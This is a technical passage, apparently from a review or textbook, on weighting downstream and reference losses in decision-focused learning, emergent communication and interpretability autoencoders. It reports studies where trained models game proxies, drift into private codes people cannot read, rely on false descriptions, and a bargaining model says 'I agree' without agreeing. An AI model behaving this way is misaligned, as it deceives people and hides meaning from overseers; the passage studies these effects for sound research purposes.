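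*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to nonlinear problems, including the newsvendor problem. It proves that, with a correctly specified model and enough data, estimating first and optimising afterwards is no more likely than decision training to produce regret above any given amount, so its advantage holds across the whole distribution of regret and not only on average. If the model is misspecified, the ranking reverses.

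Near the best decision, regret grows roughly with the square of the errors in the estimated parameters. When the model is correct and the sample is large, maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a probability model, gives the smallest errors. Regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n under both maximum likelihood and training for decisions, so the regret of the two methods differs by a constant factor.

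Suppose the warehouse from earlier still wants to order the 80th percentile of demand, and demand follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 20 crates. If it estimates the average from 100 days of demand and calculates the percentile from the curve, it typically misses the best order by 2 crates. If it chooses the order that would have earned the most on those 100 days, it typically misses by about 2.9 crates and has about twice the regret. More data shrinks both misses but barely changes their ratio. If real demand is skewed, however, the percentile calculated from a bell curve is wrong, and more data won't correct it.

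These results give a statistical reason to keep a prediction loss, but they compare training on each loss alone, not on a mixture of the two. Engineers rarely know how badly a model is misspecified. A mixture is most likely to help when the model is somewhat misspecified and the data are limited, as in the directed regression experiments.

### What a prediction loss adds when regret is flat

Regret is also hard to minimise by gradient descent because it jumps when the decision switches from one option to another. In the supplier example, if the forecast for B stays at 10.8, regret drops from 1 to 0 as the forecast for A falls below 10.8. The gradient is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at it, so it gives no direction for adjusting the forecast.

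Liu shows that, for linear problems with a fixed set of allowed decisions, even expected regret, which averages over uncertain costs, has a zero gradient at almost every forecast. Doubling both forecasts also leaves the company's choice, and therefore its regret, unchanged.

The mean squared error does have a gradient, which is 0.9 for A and −0.2 for B when the forecasts are 10.9 and 10.8. With λ at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one update moves the forecasts to 10.81 and 10.82, and the order goes to A. A smaller λ would move the forecasts in the same direction but take more steps.

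Liu's results also explain why this direction is sensible. If every forecast moves towards its true value by the same proportion, regret never increases. Regret also has an upper bound that depends on the forecasting errors. In the supplier example, it cannot exceed the sum of the two absolute errors, which is 1.1 for the forecast that leads to a regret of 1. Reducing the errors lowers that bound, although a limited model may be unable to reduce them all at once.

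Where regret is flat, its gradient is zero, and adding a prediction loss doesn't change that. The combined gradient is then λ times the gradient of the squared error, so the forecaster learns only what it would have learned from training on accuracy alone. Training it for decisions still requires a useful gradient, which can come from smoothing the decision or replacing regret with a substitute loss. One widely used substitute is SPO+, a convex loss that is never less than the regret.

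### The regret gradient as a filtered prediction error

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, found a direct relation between the two gradients. It holds for decisions that respond smoothly to the forecasts, which requires a curved objective and constraints that do not switch between binding and slack under a small change. In that case:

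regret gradient = Π · H⁻¹ · (ĉ − c)

The last factor is the prediction error, which is also the gradient of the squared error up to a constant. H is the curvature of the objective, and H⁻¹ enlarges errors in directions where the decision responds strongly. Π is a projection that removes the part of the error that can't affect the decision because of the binding constraints.

Suppose the company can split its order between the suppliers, and its objective includes a penalty of half the sum of the squared shares, which favours even splits. With forecasts of 10.9 for A and 10.8 for B, it orders 45 per cent from A. The forecast errors are +0.9 for A and −0.2 for B, which average 0.35. Raising both forecasts by the same amount cannot change the split, because the shares must sum to 1. The projection therefore subtracts 0.35 from each error, leaving a regret gradient of +0.55 for A and −0.55 for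 B.

With the forecast of 5 and 20, the company orders everything from A. B's share cannot fall below zero, so a small change in the forecast no longer affects the order. The projection removes the entire error, and the regret gradient is zero even though the mean squared error is 53.

The same relation shows that if the company adds λ times the squared error, errors that affect the split get a weight of 1 + λ in the example, while other errors get a weight of λ. The combined loss therefore puts more weight on errors that affect the decision but still penalizes errors in the overall price level.

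Lee, Jin and Lee turned the formula into a training method called PEAR. Linear programs have objectives with no curvature, so they add a small quadratic term. The resulting gradient can still be weak, so they also put back a little of the error that the projection removed. In their main experiments, the part they put back is a tenth as long as the part the projection kept.

They tested how much decision-irrelevant error to put back on two standard problems, finding the shortest path through a grid and choosing items for a knapsack with limited capacity. On the hardest version of the knapsack problem, regret was 0.477 per cent of the best possible value with none put back, 0.406 per cent at a strength of 0.05, and 0.653 per cent at 0.5. On the path problem, the strength made little difference. A small amount of decision-irrelevant error can therefore help training even when only regret matters,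 but too much interferes with the decision signal.

### Mixing the losses in portfolio selection

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, trained forecasters on a weighted sum of the two losses:

α · regret + (1 − α) · mean squared error

The forecaster's α ranges from 0, where it trains only on accuracy, to 1, where it trains only on regret. A small neural network predicted the next day's stock returns from the previous 60 days. An optimiser then chose the portfolio that maximised expected return minus a penalty for variance. The researchers tested four values of the penalty's coefficient, the risk aversion. They used stocks in the DOW 30 and S&P 100 indices from 2010 to 2024, and trained every version with five random seeds.

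The table gives the Sharpe ratio, which divides a portfolio's return by its variability, so higher is better.

| Stocks | Risk aversion | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOW 30 | 0.1 | 0.681 | 1.138 | 1.228 | 0.699 | 0.593 |
| DOW 30 | 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.754 | 1.302 | 1.051 | 0.641 |
| DOW 30 | 1 | 0.519 | 0.775 | 1.150 | 1.311 | 0.763 |
| DOW 30 | 5 | 0.531 | 0.932 | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.738 |
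| S&P 100 | 0.1 | 0.734 | 0.744 | 0.513 | 0.386 | 1.179 |
| S&P 100 | 0.5 | 0.578 | 0.769 | 0.701 | 1.217 | 0.769 |
| S&P 100 | 1 | 0.540 | 0.746 | 1.260 | 0.801 | 0.949 |
| S&P 100 | 5 | 0.838 | 0.831 | 0.585 | 0.855 | 0.928 |

Lee and colleagues write that intermediate values of α consistently outperform both extremes. This is true on the DOW 30, where all three mixtures beat both extremes at every level of risk aversion. But on the S&P 100, pure regret does best when risk aversion is 0.1 or 5, and it has the highest average across the four rows (0.96, compared with 0.81 for the best mixture).

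If α made no difference, all three mixtures would beat both extremes in only about one row in ten. The DOW 30 results would therefore be strong evidence for mixing if the four rows were independent, but all four use the same stocks and years. The researchers give no margins of error for these ratios. In the later study by Lee, Jin and Lee, which also used S&P 100 stocks and five seeds, the Sharpe ratios of decision-trained models had standard deviations of 0.47 to 0.63 across seeds, which is larger than many of the gaps in the table.

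The effects on the losses are clearer. Every forecaster trained partly or wholly on regret had lower regret on new data than the one trained on accuracy alone. Squared error rose steadily with α and was by far the highest when α was 1.

#### Whether the forecast biases are useful

As α increased, the forecasters overestimated the returns of stocks that the optimiser bought and underestimated those of stocks it left out. Lee and colleagues call these biases "features, not flaws", because they accompany better portfolios. They suggest that investors who forecast returns to choose a portfolio should not judge a model by its accuracy.

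The explanation starts from a portfolio without constraints, where the regret gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Suppose two stocks are equally volatile and have a correlation of 0.9. If one forecast is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the gradient is 19 times as large as when both are off by that amount in the same direction. This is because the stocks usually move together, so the portfolio depends heavily on the difference between their forecasts.

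This accounts for the different weighting of errors, but not fully for the biases. Without constraints, the forecast with the lowest expected regret is the true average return, which has no bias. Limits on what the optimiser may hold probably contribute to them. Once a stock has reached its maximum share of the portfolio, predicting an even higher return does not change the portfolio, so regret does not penalise the exaggeration, but a squared-error term does.

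Training on regret alone also made the portfolios much less diversified. When the optimiser was allowed to put everything into one stock, it did so at every level of risk aversion with the regret-trained forecaster. With the accuracy-trained forecaster, the average number of stocks it held ranged from 1.4 at the lowest risk aversion to 4.0 at the highest. The regret-trained forecasts were so extreme that the optimiser's risk penalty had no visible effect on the number of stocks.

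The biases may therefore help one optimiser with fixed rules, but they would mislead a risk manager who used the same forecasts to estimate next year's income.

### When the decision problem changes

A forecaster may also be used for a changed version of the decision it was trained for. Lee, Jin and Lee tested this by changing the constraints after training. In the route problem, they trained on journeys between two opposite corners of a grid and tested on journeys between the other two. In the knapsack problem, they trained with a capacity of half the items' total weight and tested with other capacities. The forecasters were linear, but the true costs and values were strongly nonlinear functions of the inputs, so every model was misspecified.

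The table gives regret as a percentage of the best possible cost or value:

| Training | Original route | New route | Original knapsack (50%) | Smaller (30%) | Larger (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.4 | 14.0 | 2.29 | 4.25 | 2.73 |
| SPO+ | 4.4 | 43.4 | 0.76 | 1.98 | 3.07 |
| PEAR | 4.2 | 21.4 | 0.44 | 1.63 | 1.23 |

Decision training cut regret by more than two thirds on the original route, but on the new route it did worse than training on accuracy. The researchers suggest that most decision-focused methods memorise the best paths instead of learning costs that carry over to other journeys. A forecaster trained on squared error gives every road segment equal weight, so its predicted costs are about as useful for one journey as for another.

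On the knapsack problem, by contrast, PEAR did better than squared error at every capacity, probably because choosing items depends mainly on how their values rank, and a good ranking remains useful when the capacity changes. The SPO+ forecaster kept its advantage with the smaller knapsack but lost it with the larger one, where the task is to choose the few items to leave out.

In a third test, the researchers trained forecasting models for portfolios that could not sell borrowed stocks, then let the optimiser make such sales. Forecasts from the models trained for accuracy again had the lowest regret, and their lead grew as the limit on these sales loosened.

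PEAR lost less than the other decision-focused methods when the route or the portfolio rules changed. On the route problem, its forecasts were also the most accurate of that group, with a mean squared error of 5.23 compared with 6.24 for SPO+. Training on accuracy gave an error of 4.59. This suggests that retaining some accuracy makes a forecaster easier to reuse. However, the tests did not vary the weight on a prediction loss, so they do not show how much weight would keep the forecasts useful on a new route, or how much of the gain on the original route it would remove.

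## Keeping messages and features meaningful when another model reads them

In decision-focused learning, the forecaster feeds an optimiser that stays the same throughout training. When the receiver is also a trained model, the two models can settle on outputs that only they can interpret. Suppose one model sees a circle, a square or a triangle and sends one word, and a second model has to name the shape. There are six ways to assign three words to three shapes, and all six give perfect results if both models use the same one, but only one matches English. With ten words and ten shapes there are 3,628,800 assignments, and a score for joint success is equally high for any of them that both models share.

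Something similar can happen inside a single network. Suppose a network's last step adds two internal numbers, 3 and 4, and a component inserted just before it changes them to 7 and 0. The output is still 7, so a loss on the output is zero. But anyone who inspects the two numbers will wrongly conclude that the second one plays no part. A reference loss can help in both cases by comparing the messages with human ones or the internal numbers with the original ones.

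### Bargaining in English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models to bargain over books, hats and balls. The items were worth 10 points in total to each negotiator, which received its own values but not its partner's. The two exchanged messages in English, and then each reported the agreed division. If the reports differed, both scored zero. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

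They then trained it with reinforcement learning on its bargaining score, using the imitation model as its partner. They kept the partner frozen because updating both models had made the language diverge from human English. After every four reinforcement-learning updates, they made one supervised update on human dialogues. The supervised update used a learning rate five times as high, which gave the human data more influence than its share of the updates alone would have.

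The language changed only a little. Perplexity, the exponential of the average reference loss per token, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on new human dialogues, so the model gave human tokens about 7 per cent less probability on average. Lewis and colleagues note that this may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. They did not test training without the supervised updates, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of those updates from that of the frozen partner.

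Much of the improvement in bargaining was specific to the imitation model. The average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10 against that model but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, because the share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5 to 67.3 per cent.

A further version also simulated how the conversation might continue before it sent each message. It often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and the partner rarely keeps bargaining. The researchers suggest that the model had learned this pattern from the human data and used the phrase to get its offers accepted. Its messages were still in ordinary English, but it used "I agree" without agreeing.

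### Supervision before self-play

In self-play, models train by playing with each other. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* compares supervised training followed by self-play with the reverse order in two games. In one, a speaker describes an object with six properties in an artificial language. In the other, a speaker describes a photograph in English and a listener picks it from a set of ten. Starting with supervised training worked better in both games.

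The three shapes help explain why. Suppose self-play comes first, and the models settle on "square" for circles, "triangle" for squares and "circle" for triangles. Engineers then train them on English examples that contain only the word "circle". This corrects one word, but "square" still means circle too, and no word is left for triangles. The researchers found this kind of damage in a small game with ten words. If supervised training comes first, "circle" already has its English meaning, and self-play only has to assign the other two words. Even then, the joint score does not favour their English meanings over the swapped ones.

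In the photograph game, alternating between supervised and self-play updates worked much better than one supervised stage followed by one self-play stage. Performance in English usually fell after each block of self-play updates and recovered after the next supervised block. Freezing the speaker during self-play improved the alternating schedule's results slightly.

Even so, some conventions specific to each pair of models remained. The researchers trained 50 pairs on the photograph game from different random starting points, with 10,000 human examples. The models tended to do slightly better with their own partners than with models from other pairs.

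### Fluent messages that people misread

Language drift is a shift away from human usage. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which models that had learned human language drifted away from it when trained with a task reward, unless additional constraints on syntax and meaning prevented this.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. Structural drift makes messages less fluent. Semantic drift makes them a worse description of what they refer to. In pragmatic drift, the models use a message to convey something a human reader would not take from it.

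In their game, a speaker sees two similar cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the scene described. The researchers trained the speaker and listener together, then tested the speaker's messages on people. They measured a message's fluency as its log-probability under a separate language model, where values closer to zero mean more ordinary English. The mixed objectives add λ times a likelihood loss on human captions to the game loss.

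| Speaker's training | Fluency | Success with trained listener | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, from scratch | – | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | −8.6 | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | −442.0 | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with KL penalty | −11.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Reward and captions, λ = 0.1 | −18.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Reward and captions, λ = 1 | −10.7 | 90% | 69% |
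| Frozen caption model, learned choice of caption | −10.0 | 83% | 86% |

With two scenes, guessing gives 50 per cent. The speaker trained on reward alone therefore had an almost perfect code that told people nothing.

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 made the language much more natural. For one scene, the speaker trained with λ = 0.1 wrote "mike is jenny on the the tent", and the one trained with λ = 1 wrote "mike is sitting on the ground". A separate measure of how well the messages fitted their scenes also improved. But people did no better with the more fluent messages, and they did worse with both mixtures than with a speaker trained on captions alone. The likelihood loss improved the wording, as it did in the summarisation experiments, but it did not make what the speaker learned from the reward useful to human readers.

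#### A code made of true sentences

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker send only captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and accurate. When they trained only the speaker's rule for choosing a caption and the listener's language processing, people picked the right scene 92 per cent of the time and the trained listener 88 per cent. When they also trained both models' image-processing networks, the listener's accuracy rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent.

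One of the messages was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the two models may have used the sentence to mean that the hat was yellow, or that the target image was darker. The sentence would still pass a test of grammar or truth.

The speaker that people understood best drew 20 captions from a frozen caption model and used reinforcement learning only to learn which one to send. This protects the wording more firmly than a reference loss does, but it works only if the frozen model already produces a suitable message.

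The researchers also tried freezing the listener after training it on informative human captions. Success with people rose from 69 to 75 per cent for the speaker with a KL penalty, but fell from 71 to 68 per cent for the mixture with λ at 0.1. Freezing stops the listener from adopting a new code, but the speaker can still learn to exploit the listener's mistakes.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests whether several models apply terms in the same way to the same events, then restricts them to the terms on which they largely agree. This cut disagreement among fine-tuned language models by 51 per cent. Models that agree with each other may still use the terms differently from people, so a test of human meaning has to include people or labels that people have checked.

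### Features that lead to the right output

Researchers also insert trained components into a network to find out what it computes. At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that list as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and researchers hope it corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of word. A sparsity penalty discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once.

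The usual loss is the squared error between the original and the rebuilt activations. This weights every number equally, however much it affects the network's output. Researchers can test the rebuilt activations by putting them back into the network. When *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) did this at layer 4 of a language model, the most likely next token stayed the same in less than 1 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent at layer 30. Early layers may be harder to rebuild, or the many layers that follow may amplify small errors.

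Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on the network's output instead. They used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model whose activations at each layer are lists of 768 numbers. They kept the model frozen and compared three losses, each with a sparsity penalty:

- Local: squared error at the autoencoder's own layer
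- Output only: KL(output with the autoencoder, original output)
- Output and later layers: the output loss + β · average squared error at the later layers

Here, the KL divergence is the downstream loss. The squared error at later layers is the reference loss, computed against the original network's activations on fixed text. β corresponds to λ.

The table compares three autoencoders at layer 6 that had a similar effect on the model's predictions. The last column shows how much each one raised the model's average prediction loss, which was originally 3.139 nats per token.

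| Training | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Output training needed far fewer active features for the same quality of prediction, partly because local training devotes features to details the network barely uses. At layer 10, the local autoencoder had 593 features in a cluster related to one direction, while the one trained on output and later layers had two. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other text changed the network's output by a KL divergence of only 0.01.

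#### Evidence of a different route

The output-only autoencoder reproduced the original predictions, but the activations at every later layer were much further from the originals than with local training. Adding the later-layer loss brought them almost as close as local training did. Braun and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that output-only training routes information through the network differently.

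One way this happens is that the activation vector shrinks. After the first token, the output-only autoencoder's vectors had on average 31 per cent of their original length, compared with 92 per cent for local training and 56 per cent with the later-layer loss. Shrinkage barely affects the output loss, because the next layers rescale activations before using them. But each layer then adds its result to the unrescaled vector. Suppose the original vector has length 100 and a later layer adds one of length 20. If the autoencoder shrinks the original to 31, the addition is more than three times as large relative to it. Shrinkage explains only part of the difference between the methods, because a gap remained when the researchers rescaled the activations before comparing them.

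The features also became arbitrary. Two output-only autoencoders trained from different random starting points learned quite different features, while the other two methods learned similar features each time. As with the words for shapes, many sets of features lead to the same output. The later-layer loss rules out many of these sets, which helps researchers who want to treat the features as facts about the network.

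To test whether the features were understandable, the researchers had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict when the feature would be active. Features trained on output and later layers scored at least as well as local ones. They did not report scores for output-only features, so this test does not show whether the later-layer loss makes features easier to understand.

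#### Accurate activations do not settle the features

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, placed the reference loss at the autoencoder's own layer, as the squared error in reconstructing that layer's activations. He trained on this loss alone for most of the run and added the output loss for the last 25 million tokens, which removed 20 to 50 per cent of the remaining rise in prediction loss. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning on both losses gave almost the same prediction loss as fine-tuning on the output loss alone, with much lower squared error.

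The effect on the features was mixed. Karvonen tested them on SAEBench, a set of tasks that measure how useful features are. One task tests whether editing a few features can change one fact about a city, such as its location, without changing another, such as its language. Fine-tuning on both losses improved this score for one type of autoencoder and lowered it for another. Autoencoders trained on both losses from the start did notably worse on this and several other tasks, although their prediction loss was similar. Karvonen suggests that the order of the training data may have contributed. He also notes that these features might be more faithful to the network's computations but harder to interpret.

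A reconstruction loss does not determine how to divide activations into features, much as a likelihood loss on captions does not determine what a speaker uses "Mike has a hat" to convey. For example, three units of one feature plus four of another can rebuild the activations 3 and 4 exactly, but so can five units of a single feature whose direction lies between those two. The sparsity penalty favours the single feature, but that does not show that the network treats it as one concept.

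### Describing activations in words

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary of features with English text. A verbaliser describes an activation, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the description alone. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training starts with explanations written by another model. Engineers then stop using these explanations and reward the verbaliser for accurate reconstruction, while still training the reconstructor. The two models can therefore adapt to each other, like the speaker and listener in the image game.

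The explanations provide a reference loss only in the first stage. In the second, a KL penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its earlier writing style. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the penalty is meant to prevent text that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand. Readable text can still mislead if the reconstructor learns to treat a false statement as a label for a particular kind of activation.

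Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence of a good description, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it contains, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev concluded that this mostly confirmed that the reconstruction cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good.

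*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested the problem in an artificial setting where the researchers knew which statements were true. Verbalisers and reconstructors trained together in the standard way consistently developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording. The share of claims that reconstruction relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. Two obvious changes to the training did not solve the problem.

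The remedy that worked was to change the model whose activations the verbaliser describes, by training it together with simple linear readouts that had to predict chosen facts from those activations. New natural language autoencoders then stated those facts correctly, without the private codes. The readouts' targets come from outside the system, so they work like reference data, but they cover only facts chosen in advance.

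## Choosing and adjusting the weight

The weights in the earlier experiments range from about 0.0016 for news summaries to 27.8 for InstructGPT, but they are not comparable because each depends on the units of both losses. Engineers therefore have to find λ again for each system, and sometimes for each version of the code.

### What the strength of a weight depends on

The right λ depends on whether the code sums or averages the token losses. Suppose a reference text has 500 tokens and the model's loss on each is 2 nats. If the code sums the losses, the total is 1,000 nats, which adds 100 to the objective when λ is 0.1. If it averages them, the loss is 2 nats and the same λ adds only 0.2. Averaging also shrinks this loss's gradient by a factor of 500, so an engineer who switches from the sum to the mean must raise λ to 50 to keep the same balance between the two losses.

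Summing the loss over tokens gives a 900-token text about nine times the influence of a 100-token text, while averaging within each text first gives them equal influence. When texts differ in length, no single change to λ can make up for this difference, so the choice between summing and averaging also affects which texts the anchor protects best.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found an averaging mistake in the open-source training tools OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory. The code averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results, instead of averaging over all the tokens in the batch. This gave more influence to tokens in mini-batches with few tokens. Fixing the mistake in OpenRLHF raised the average test score of a model trained on worked solutions from 48.3 to 49.1.

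They found a more damaging bug in DeepSpeed, a library that several such tools use. When a batch is too large for the hardware, DeepSpeed splits it into parts and adds up their gradients. In one configuration, only the first part's gradient reached the optimiser. Fixing this bug alone raised the score from 48.3 to 53.4. These tests involved only supervised training, but the same bug could disable a guard. It would discard the reference loss, whatever the value of λ, in code that adds the reference gradient second, as InstructGPT's did.

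If the code sums the loss over reference examples, doubling the reference batch doubles the loss's effective weight. If the code averages over them, as InstructGPT's did, a larger batch only makes the gradient less noisy.

The scale of the reward also affects the balance. With raw rewards, multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing λ by 10. GRPO avoids this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt, but the balance then varies from prompt to prompt. If all the answers to a prompt are right, or all are wrong, every answer's weight is zero and only the reference loss trains the model.

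Engineers can bring the losses to a common scale before weighting them. *D2ML* (2026) trains one model on three kinds of drug-screening data and normalises each loss by its moving average. It then applies fixed weights of 3.0, 1.5 and 2.0, chosen by a hyperparameter search. Normalising by a moving average would weaken a guard against gaming. If gaming doubles a reference loss that is divided by its recent average, the divisor soon doubles too, and the reference gradient counts for half as much. Using the loss at the start of training as a fixed divisor avoids the problem.

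### Sweeping the weight

Engineers rarely know even the order of magnitude of a suitable λ. They can try values on a logarithmic grid, such as 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and then test more values near the best one. Each run should start from the same model and last as long as the final one, because a weak anchor can look safe in a short run. For each λ, they record the downstream score, the reference loss and a third measure not used in training.

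Suppose the warehouse pays 3 to dispose of each unsold crate, and the profit formula omits this charge. The third measure is the profit in the accounts, which includes the charge.

| λ | Crates ordered | Profit by the formula | Squared gap above its minimum | Profit in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 79.4 | 320.0 | 865 | 225.4 |
| 0.01 | 75.0 | 318.8 | 625 | 234.4 |
| 0.03 | 68.8 | 313.7 | 352 | 242.8 |
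| 0.1 | 60.0 | 300.0 | 100 | 246.0 |
| 0.3 | 54.3 | 286.9 | 18 | 242.7 |
| 1 | 51.4 | 279.2 | 2 | 239.5 |

A plot of the third column against the fourth shows the trade-off at each weight. Raising the weight from 0.001 to 0.03 removes more than half of the excess squared error and lowers computed profit by about 6. But the plot can't determine which weight to choose, because the smallest is best by the formula, the largest by squared error, and 0.1 by the accounts.

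The two training losses will always disagree in this way if training finds the true minimum of the combined loss. Let θ₁ be the best parameters for a smaller weight λ₁, and θ₂ the best for a larger weight λ₂. Each does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

L_down(θ₁) + λ₁ L_ref(θ₁) ≤ L_down(θ₂) + λ₁ L_ref(θ₂)

L_down(θ₂) + λ₂ L_ref(θ₂) ≤ L_down(θ₁) + λ₂ L_ref(θ₁)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(L_ref(θ₂) − L_ref(θ₁)) ≤ 0, so the larger weight cannot give a higher reference loss. The first line then implies that the smaller weight cannot give a higher downstream loss. An engineer who chooses the weight by downstream loss will therefore choose the smallest on the grid, and one who chooses by reference loss will choose the largest.

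In practice, a moderate reference loss can improve the downstream score on new data by reducing overfitting or keeping training stable. That is a good reason to use one, but a higher proxy score is not evidence that the component has stopped gaming the proxy.

The third measure should be closer to the real aim than the proxy is. The portfolio researchers used the Sharpe ratio, Paulus and colleagues used readability ratings of their summaries, and OpenAI used human ratings and public tests when it tried different values of InstructGPT's coefficient.

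Such measures are often slow, expensive or noisy, so engineers don't simply train on them. In the warehouse, the profit shown in the accounts differs by about 21 a day between weights of 0.001 and 0.1, but it varies by hundreds from one day to the next. If the owners tried each weight on different days, they would need roughly 1,700 days per weight for the gap to reach twice its standard error. If they replayed the same recorded days through both forecasters, about 110 days would be enough. In this simple case, they could also add the disposal charge to the formula.

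A sweep over weights can also miss good compromises. *AutoScale* (2025) notes that weighted sums fail to find solutions on the non-convex part of the trade-off curve. Suppose a component has three possible versions, with downstream and reference losses of 0 and 10, 6 and 6, and 10 and 0. If λ is the weight on the reference loss, the middle version beats the first only when λ is above 1.5 and beats the last only when λ is below 0.67, so no weight selects it. Minimizing the downstream loss under a limit on the reference loss could select it.

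### Schedules that end with the reward

Some methods change the weight during training. MIXER, which Ranzato and colleagues used for translation and headlines, gradually switches from likelihood to reward. In its first mixed stage, it applies the likelihood loss to the first T − Δ words of a T-word sentence and the reward to the last Δ. After each set number of passes through the data, it shortens the likelihood portion by another Δ words, until the reward covers the whole sentence. With 20-word sentences and Δ = 2, the likelihood loss covers 18 words in the first mixed stage, 16 in the second, and none by the tenth.

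This schedule needs careful tuning. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) found MIXER very sensitive to the form of the schedule and to other settings, including the learning rate.

Schedules like this remove the anchor late in training, when the policy has had the most time to find weaknesses in the proxy. In the earlier one-parameter example, the resting point depends on the current λ, not its history. If λ falls from 9 to 0.05 and training continues long enough, θ ends at 20, where the true value is −180. A decaying weight can protect the component in the final phase only if its last value is strong enough.

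### Balancing the gradients

*GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) proposed using gradients to set the loss weights in networks that learn several tasks at once. The method measures the length of each task's weighted gradient and uses the average length as a common target. It then adjusts the weights towards equal lengths, while also trying to make all the tasks improve at the same pace (*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks*, 2020). Chen and colleagues report that this matched or beat an exhaustive grid search, with only one setting to tune.

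If the downstream gradient has length 0.2 and the reference gradient has length 5, multiplying the reference gradient by λ = 0.04 makes their lengths equal. This balanced λ is a convenient centre for a sweep because it adjusts for units. If the code changes the reference loss from a sum to a mean over 500 tokens, the reference gradient becomes 500 times shorter and the balanced λ becomes 500 times larger.

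Continuous balancing, however, can defeat the purpose of a guard. In the one-parameter example, the downstream gradient is −1 and the reference gradient is θ. Balancing them to equal length sets λ = 1/θ, which makes the combined gradient −1 + (1/θ) · θ, or zero, for every positive θ. A component that has already drifted to θ = 4, where the true value is −4, therefore stays there. A fixed weight of 1 would bring it back to θ = 1 because the reference gradient grows with θ, but balancing cancels that growth.

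Later comparisons also cast doubt on balancing for its original purpose. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) shows that simply adding the task losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat complex multi-task methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reports large experiments on language and vision tasks in which specialised methods did no better than traditional optimisation could.

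*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) offers a possible reason. It trained new networks with the loss weights fixed at values that adaptive methods had produced. The results were competitive, and the adaptive weights had themselves settled at constant values later in training. However, one set of fixed weights gave very uneven results, so the values still have to be chosen well. According to *AutoScale*, the main difficulty is still finding good weights with little compute, which it tries to do within a single training run.

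In multi-task learning, each task usually matters for its own sake, so these studies are better evidence about the overhead of an elaborate method than about which method prevents gaming.

### Adaptive weights for reasoning models

Several methods from 2025 adapt the mix of demonstrations and reinforcement learning for language models that solve mathematics problems. The reference data are worked solutions by a stronger model, and the reward mainly depends on whether the final answer is correct. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, call their method CHORD and minimise

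(1 − μ) · L_down + μ · L_ref

This is equivalent to setting λ = μ/(1 − μ), apart from the overall step size. In the first version, μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then stays there, so λ falls from 9 to about 0.05.

The model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 other problems. AMC and AIME are mathematics competitions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the average length, in tokens, of the mathematics answers.

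| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| Demonstrations, then reward | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 4,830 |
| Decaying μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
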